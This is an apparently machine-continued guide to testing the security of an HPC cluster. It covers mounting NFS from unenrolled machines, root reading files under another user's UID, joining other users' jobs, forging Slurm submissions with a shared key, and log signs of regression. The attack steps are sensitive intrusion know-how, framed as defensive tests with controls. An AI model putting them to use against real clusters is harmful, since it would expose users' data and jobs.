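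Each test also needs a control, a similar but legitimate action that should succeed. Without one, a test that checks whether an unenrolled machine is blocked from mounting storage would appear to pass when the file server is down.

These tests can run on a test partition, but trying auth/slurm requires the separate test cluster that SchedMD recommended to Nielsen. Even a good test cluster won't show what happens when 4,096 ranks start at once, so the first large job after a change needs watching too.

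| Test | Now | After step 8 | After step 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| An unenrolled machine mounts storage | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Root reads a user's file without that user's ticket | Fail | Fail | Pass for directories that require Kerberos |
| One user's process joins another user's job | Fail | Pass for TCP and UDP | The same, until step 12 covers RDMA |
| A node submits work for a user who has no job there | Fail | Fail | Fail within a Slurm cluster, pass between clusters |

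### Mounting storage from an unenrolled machine

The testers switch off one node of the test partition and give its address to a spare machine that has no certificate. They reuse the node's address because the export list might reject a machine with any other address, and the test would then show nothing about certificates.

The testers then try to mount each export from the spare machine, using every NFS version the server offers. They try without TLS, with TLS but no certificate, and with a certificate from an authority that the server doesn't trust. As a control, they install a valid certificate on the same machine, try to mount the export again, and then delete the certificate.

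A pass shows that the server accepts only enrolled machines for that export, but not that it verifies users, because an enrolled machine can still send any UID. A failure means anyone who can take over a permitted address can read and change users' files. NIST warns that such a machine would have complete control of the data and might gain privileges in other zones.

### Reading a user's file as root

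Test account A owns a file that only A may read, and has never logged in to the test node. Root on that node runs a program under A's UID that tries to open the file. As a control, A logs in with a Kerberos ticket and opens the file normally.

If root tries to open the file as UID 0, this test appears to pass even with AUTH_SYS, because root squash refuses the request.

A pass shows that the server no longer relies on this node to identify the user. It doesn't show that A is protected on nodes that hold A's ticket. If the test fails on an export that is supposed to require Kerberos, there are three usual causes: the server still accepts AUTH_SYS, an old ticket is still on the node, or the node is allowed to request tickets for users who aren't there.

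With AUTH_SYS, this test fails even if mutual TLS works, because TLS authenticates only the node. Until Kerberos is in place, the site can limit the damage by moving confidential files to a server that only a few nodes may mount.

### Joining another user's job

Account A starts a job with a TCPStore on one test node. From another test node, account B tries to connect to the store and read a harmless test value. As a control, a second process owned by A tries the same thing from the same node as B, and should succeed. The testers repeat this with UDP.

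They should also run the test against every compute node, because each node enforces the firewall's rules itself, and jobs on a node where the firewall service has stopped are unprotected. Guo and colleagues say in the draft overlay that scanning one of several identical nodes for vulnerabilities may be enough. That is true for checking software versions, but it can miss a stopped firewall service on another node.

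This test shows whether an ordinary account can reach another user's job over the network. If it can, any user could read or replace the job's NCCL unique ID. Before running the test, the testers should confirm that accounts A and B share no group, because the firewall deliberately allows connections within the listener's primary group.

An NCCL error doesn't count as a pass, because NCCL may reject a process for having the wrong magic value or a rank number already in use, even when the port is open to everyone.

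RDMA needs its own test because the firewall doesn't cover programs that use InfiniBand's connection manager. Prout and colleagues list two other paths that remained open on their systems: file names in shared temporary directories and a type of local socket that has no file permissions. Whole-node allocation keeps other users away from both on compute nodes but not on login nodes.

### Submitting work for an absent user

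Account A has a job on a test node, and account B has none there. Root on that node starts a program under B's UID, and the program submits a job that does nothing. As a control, B submits the same job from a login node.

No standard Slurm configuration passes this test, with or without TLS, because SchedMD requires all hosts to share one key. The change notes for Slurm 26.05 list some narrower checks, such as refusing a ping reply from the wrong node, but these don't limit which users a node may represent.

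Giving each host its own key wouldn't be enough either. The controller could verify that a request came from node 37, but it would also have to check whether B had a job there. Login nodes would need an exception to this check, since users submit their first jobs from them.

The site should record this result as a known failure, with the name of someone responsible for it, and not drop the test. These measures limit the consequences:

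- A separate Slurm cluster reduces the number of nodes within reach. The test has a version that can pass here: root on a node of the main cluster should fail to submit a job to the confidential cluster.
- Expiry dates in `slurm.jwks` limit how long a stolen key works.
- Prompt updates and safer containers make it harder to become root.
- Whole-node allocation and `pam_slurm_adopt` limit which users' data is on a node when an intruder arrives.

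Slurm's `AllocNodes` setting can make this test appear to pass. It limits which hosts can submit jobs to a partition, so a site can allow only the login nodes. But SchedMD notes that slurmctld gets the sender's host name from the address in the MUNGE credential, which anyone with the key can forge. The slurmd daemons on other nodes would also still accept forged requests. The setting makes an attack harder, but it also prevents job scripts from submitting follow-up jobs.

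### Misleading signs of success

Encryption is the most common source of false confidence. A packet capture of NFS over TLS shows unreadable data whether or not the client has a certificate, so only the test with the unenrolled machine can distinguish the two cases.

NFS can also fall back to unencrypted traffic without an error if the client doesn't require TLS. To test this, the administrator turns off TLS on a test server and tries to mount from an enrolled node, which should fail. Myklebust and Lever add that a successful check on one port doesn't show that TLS is available on another, so each storage service needs its own test.

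Slurm's daemons log which TLS plugin they load at startup. SchedMD gives the messages as `tls/s2n loaded` when encryption is on and `tls/none loaded` when it isn't. A cluster can have all its certificates in place and still log `tls/none` because nobody set `TLSType`. The administrator has to set it in both `slurm.conf` and `slurmdbd.conf`, and should check every daemon's log.

Both messages are logged at debug level and may be missing at a lower logging level, so the absence of `tls/none` proves nothing. `DebugFlags=TLS` provides a more direct check by recording the encryption method of each connection, but it produces so much output that it should be on only briefly. Even if a connection is encrypted, the client may not have presented a certificate.

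auth/slurm has a fallback of its own. If a host can't read `slurm.jwks`, it uses the older single-key file, `slurm.key`, when there is one. A host could then return to a key that the site thought it had replaced. A site that uses `slurm.jwks` doesn't need `slurm.key` and should delete it everywhere.

### Logs that reveal regressions

A test shows how the cluster behaves on one day. Between tests, an administrator can watch for these signs that a protection has stopped working:

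| Log | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| Slurm daemons at startup | `tls/none`, or a daemon that loads MUNGE after the move to auth/slurm |
| slurmctld, with `DebugFlags=AuditRPCs` | A job submission from a compute node where that user has no job |
| slurmd | A request to start work that matches no job in the controller's records |
| File server | A connection without TLS or a client certificate, or AUTH_SYS on a directory that requires Kerberos |
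| User-based firewall | A node that records no decisions while parallel jobs are starting on it |
| SSH | A root login from one compute node to another, or a user's login to a node where the user has no job |
| Certificate authority | A new certificate for a node that nobody has reinstalled |
| Kerberos server | A ticket request from a node where the user has neither a session nor a job |
| Provisioning server | An image download by a node that is already running |

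"Towards Remote Procedure Call Encryption by Default" (Myklebust and Lever) requires NFS software that supports TLS to log which security mode it selects, so the file server's log entry should be available on any system that follows this standard.

Large clusters produce so many log entries that sites often have to discard some. In the draft overlay, Guo and colleagues give logs from the management zone the highest priority and those from the computing zone one of the lowest. This order suits most events, but a forged request sent straight to slurmd may leave a record only on the compute node. Guo and colleagues also warn that cutting logs of privileged actions may be riskier than cutting others, which is a good reason to keep slurmd's records of requests from root.

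Compute nodes should send these records to a central server immediately. A diskless node loses them if that server is unavailable, and anyone with root access to a node can delete its local logs or stop it from sending new ones. Administrators should therefore check any node that suddenly stops sending records.

The site should repeat the four tests after every major upgrade, new boot image or change of file server. At the HPC facility Denis described, the file server's port check stopped working when the site moved from NFS version 3 to version 4, although nobody had changed the rule.
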